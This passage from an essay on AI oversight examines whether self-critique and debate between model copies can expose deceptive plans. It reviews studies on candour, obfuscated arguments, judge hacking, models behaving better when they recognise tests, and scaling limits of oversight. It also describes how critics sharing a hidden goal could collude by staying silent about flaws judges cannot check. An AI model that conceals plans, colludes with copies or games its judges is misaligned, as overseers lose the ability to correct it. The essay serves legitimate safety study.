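| More capable, less candid | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 27% |

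The last model almost always has the information that its plan is deceptive, yet its self-critique exposes little more than a third as many of its plans as before. Once access reaches 0.90, it has little room to rise, and even perfect access could not make up for a fall in candour below 0.81.

A test that measured only access would show the last model improving. Developers could be misled in this way if they tested the model only on its accidental errors, which it has no reason to hide.

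The formula gives the share of deceptive plans that self-critique exposes, but the number missed also depends on how many the model makes. If the current model makes 1,000 deceptive plans, self-critique misses about 271. If the less candid model makes only 100, self-critique misses about 73, even though that model's critiques are much less reliable. Training that prevents deception can therefore reduce the danger while making self-critique a worse check on the deception that remains.

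### Extrapolating beyond human ability

Models surpass people at different tasks at different times, so these trends may not extend to models that exceed people at everything. A model can beat every human contestant at the Putnam and still miss errors in its own research proofs. Developers already face the problem of overseeing models that outperform people in some fields, but the evidence from those fields may not apply to others.

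Extrapolation also assumes that what researchers can measure resembles what they can't. Each of these studies needed a known answer, such as a trivia fact, a sum or a behaviour researchers had implanted. Models may keep improving on such tests while getting worse at disclosing plans that nobody can check. Even on tasks within human ability, Cooney and colleagues found that their detectors did well on lies models were instructed to tell but failed on lies that came from training.

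The trends are also based on models that differ in more than capability. Developers change the training data, the reward and the amount of reasoning along with model size, so a correlation across 31 models is not enough to predict the effect of the next training method. If developers begin to penalise models for what their critiques reveal, models could become much less candid within a single generation.

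More capable models may also be better at recognising tests. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites evidence that models behave more safely when they recognise a test, and that this effect grows with scale. Candour measured in tests could therefore rise even if candour in ordinary use stayed the same or fell.

Critiques might remain useful where human judgement fails. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security flaw that no human knows about. People would label programs containing it as safe, so a model trained on those labels would learn to rate them as safe too. But if people could recognise the flaw once someone explained it, a model trained to write critiques that people find valid might still point it out. Critiques (C) could then be more trustworthy than ratings (D). They would not help with a flaw that the model cannot put into words, or one that people cannot understand even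 after an explanation.

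## Can people use a critique that they could not have written?

A model that is more capable than its overseers can still help them if its critique leads to something they can confirm for themselves, such as an entry in a log or the result of a test. For example, few people could factor 8,051 in their heads, but if a critic objects that it isn't prime because 83 divides it, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the critic said only that 8,051 isn't prime, people would have to trust the critic.

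### Checking a proof and checking a plan

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on it and found that the equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning they predict an infinite speed. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. According to Scientific American, this "all but guarantees its correctness".

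Nobody has to follow such a proof or trust the agents that wrote it. Even if the agents had a hidden goal, the proof would still be valid. People do have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, but that statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

No program can check the claim "this plan is not deceptive" in this way. Proving that the model did not intend to mislead anyone would require formal definitions of belief and intention, and a complete record of why the model chose the plan. A reviewer could also find nothing wrong in 100 steps of an agent's work and miss a deception in the next one.

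People can check an accusation more easily than a reassurance. If a critic says that an agent deleted a failing test, a person can check whether it did, although this won't show why. But the critic also needs an incentive to make the accusation.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving the critic that reason by training two copies of a model to argue against each other:

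1. Both copies receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which copy said the most true and useful things.
4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

The judge doesn't need to hear every argument, because each copy attacks what it thinks is the other's weakest point. The debate then follows that one dispute until it reaches a question the judge can settle.

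*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one copy of an AI system writes a large change to a program and another copy reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first copy defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first copy cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company is running a different version of the library. A person can now settle the debate by checking which version the company runs, without reading the program.

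A debate can also settle questions that would take too long to answer directly. Suppose a copy called Alice says there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says that 95 are below 500, she has to claim 74 in the upper half, where there are only 73. Bob challenges that half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A false count of the primes below a billion would take about 30 divisions.

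### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues compared debate with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H. H is always right about the statements it can judge, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

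| Who advises the judge | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) | P |
| One adviser, who offers evidence x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| An adviser, and a critic who replies with y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, with more turns for longer questions | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

One adviser is enough for the judge to settle problems in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check, such as the factor 83. If two debaters argue perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe it also includes much harder problems.

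Irving and colleagues call these comparisons "analogies only". The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best argument, and that the judge never makes a mistake. But *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning, and that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

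Training might not produce perfect debaters either. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both copies of the model become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and are then beaten by a copy that starts lying again.

### Giving the critic a reason to object

A model that reviews its own work may gain nothing by finding a fault. In a debate between two copies of a model, the critic gains whenever it convinces the judge that the other copy's work is faulty, so it does worse if it is lazy or lenient. This incentive could counteract the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models judged their own patches. It would also reward a model for mentioning the kind of flaws that, in experiments by Saunders and colleagues, seemed to affect models' ratings but not their critiques.

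The same incentive encourages false accusations. The other copy can answer them, but this protects an honest planner only if the judge can tell which side is right. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" and say only experiments can establish where this is true.

They also suggest letting each copy read the other's activations. They think this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The critic would then have access to the planner's information and a reason to reveal it. But the judge couldn't read the activations, so the critic would still have to find evidence that a person could check.

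### Flaws that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), they report that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a planner defends a plan with a 1,000-step argument that fails if any step is false. One step is false, but neither copy knows which. A judge with time to check 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of checking the false one. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, and the 20 checks found no errors, the judge should still put the probability of a flaw at 49.5%.

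The critic can truthfully say that the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have no practical way to tell the two cases apart.

Random checks work much better on an argument that can survive a few errors. If a share f of the steps is false, the chance that k random checks miss every false step is about

(1 − f)ᵏ

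Suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are false. Then f is at least 0.1 for a failed argument, so 20 checks would miss every error at most about 12% of the time. If all 20 checks found no error, the probability that the argument fails would drop from 50% to about 11%.

A dishonest debater builds an obfuscated argument from many supporting claims. Each claim would probably be true if the debater's answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. Tests show that it has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell could factor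 the number.

They doubt this particular trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on finding factors. But they could build less recognisable versions for every physics question they were studying.

Debaters with unlimited computing power would find the flaw, so the problem does not contradict the PSPACE result. But Barnes and Christiano think that for realistic debaters, the guarantee covers only problems in MA, a version of NP in which the checker can make random choices. In theory, this removes most of what a second debater adds.

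An expert can also be right for reasons that are hard to explain. A critic might recognise a deceptive plan from having seen many similar ones, but have no argument short enough for a person to follow.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. The method in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) works with an honest debater of limited computing power, but it requires such a written argument. For a large program, this would mean documenting in detail why every part of the code works.

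The prover-estimator protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues tries to avoid this. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she has to defend that claim by dividing it in turn. In the last round, a human judges who was right. Alice scores higher the further off Bob's estimate was, but loses if she named the wrong direction.

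Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice therefore can't benefit from an error that she can't locate. Bob doesn't need to locate it either, as long as his probabilities reflect that one of the ten claims is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can assign such probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's.

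An honest prover can also win, but only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly herself and her argument is stable. Stable means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρε, where ρ is a fairly small number. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict has a ρ of 4 no matter how many studies there are. An argument with ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10.

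Stability also affects how strongly training rewards honesty. If Alice divides her claim d times, her guaranteed average reward is only

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

With three divisions, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Training might not pick up such a weak signal. The computing power Bob needs also rises steeply with the number of claims at each division, so that number has to stay small.

The protocol rejects a true claim if no stable argument supports it. That is the safer error, but an honest planner with a sound plan could lose because the only available defence of it was unstable. A July 2026 revision corrected the proof's definition of stability. The result is theoretical, and the protocol still relies on correct human judgements at the end. The protocol could help a critic challenge a long argument that a plan is harmless, but not if the last disputed point is an intention that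 nobody can observe.

### What happens with real judges

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges did better with a debate than with one adviser, but the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The gains were also larger when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both advantages. A model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its own answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared the judge's score (an average F1 for right and wrong answers) with its score without the critic. They also examined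 some of the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
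| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to show which difference matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

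Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer may get most of the benefit of debate by asking a second copy of the model for one critique, at least when judging finished answers. Elasky and colleagues did not test whether longer debates are more useful for training. Their critic was looking for mistakes rather than lies, and the tasks had answers that a program could verify.

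In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge debates on ten unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their subject. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

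Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser arguing for either the true or the false statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. The debate group started with lower accuracy, so part of its improvement may just be a return to the average. Its final accuracy was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

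People who were confident after a debate were right more often. Across two of the experiments, judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were 75% accurate, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

AI judges gave less consistent results. When the researchers did not give them a starting belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests that weak judges may need a different format. When two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with a debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

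Using debate in training adds a further difficulty, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models could easily learn to exploit AI judges of school-level mathematics with ordinary wrong solutions, without special tricks. Debate may help. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit their reward less than models trained in the standard way on an AI judge's feedback.

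### When the overseer falls further behind

In most of these experiments, the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated what happens as the difference grows. Models of varying ability played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. The researchers measured general ability on the Elo scale from chess. A player with a 400-point advantage in a game should win about 10 times in 11.

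They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system were 400 points more capable than the overseer. The overseer could use a chain of intermediate models, each of which checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of five checks that each succeed 90% of the time would succeed only 59% of the time.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---:|
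| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is high only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In all four games, success generally fell as the difference in ability increased.

One result from the backdoor game is more encouraging. More capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but an overseer could spot these as easily as working backdoors from weaker models. Real backdoors may be much harder to find, because those in the game were simple and often obvious to people. Engels and colleagues also had to tell the models to deceive, and they extended straight lines fitted to the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed. The estimates are therefore better evidence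 that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows than of how often it would fail in practice. They also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other.

### Mistakes that models share

A critic adds little if it misses most of the flaws that the planner misses. Suppose a planner misses a flaw in 10% of its plans. If a critic also misses 10% of flaws, and its mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, both will miss the flaw in only 1% of plans. But if the critic misses 80% of the flaws that the planner misses, both will miss the flaw in 8% of plans.

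*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) studied how much the mistakes of 130 models overlap. Two models that each get 90% of questions right would both be right on 81% of them by chance, so the researchers measured how much more the models agreed than chance would predict. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

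Similarity also affected how models judged one another. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was in fact more accurate, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen's 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test. All nine judges favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the judged models' accuracy.

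These results come from multiple-choice tests of older models, and Goel and colleagues did not show that similarity caused the favouritism. Still, the results reveal a conflict in the design of debate. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to share weights so that neither is strong enough to get away with lying, but two copies of one model will probably also miss the same flaws. A critic from another developer might catch more, but it would lack any advantage that sharing the planner's weights gives in recognising the planner's deception. If the trend towards similar mistakes continues, such critics will also catch fewer of the flaws that the planner misses.

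### When both copies want the same thing

In a debate, each copy's score depends on beating the other, but the two can still share a hidden goal. Suppose that, by that goal's standards, the success of a deceptive plan is worth 5 and winning a debate is worth 1. A critic that exposed the plan would gain 1 and lose 5, so it would do better to raise a minor objection and lose the debate.

The copies might be able to collude without communicating, because each could work out that the other would reason in the same way. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters would collude if developers rewarded both for seeming honest, which is one reason they insist that one side's gain be the other's loss. That rule covers only the rewards within the debate. Training would penalise a critic for keeping quiet about a flaw that could have won it the debate, but a scheming critic could point out every flaw the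 judge was able to confirm and keep quiet only about those the judge probably couldn't.

Even if two copies have no hidden goal, training that rewards them for convincing a person may turn both into human simulators that never mention a deception no person would recognise. More copies of the same model wouldn't help with either problem. A separately trained critic is less likely to share a hidden goal, but it would usually have to find the deception from the transcript alone.
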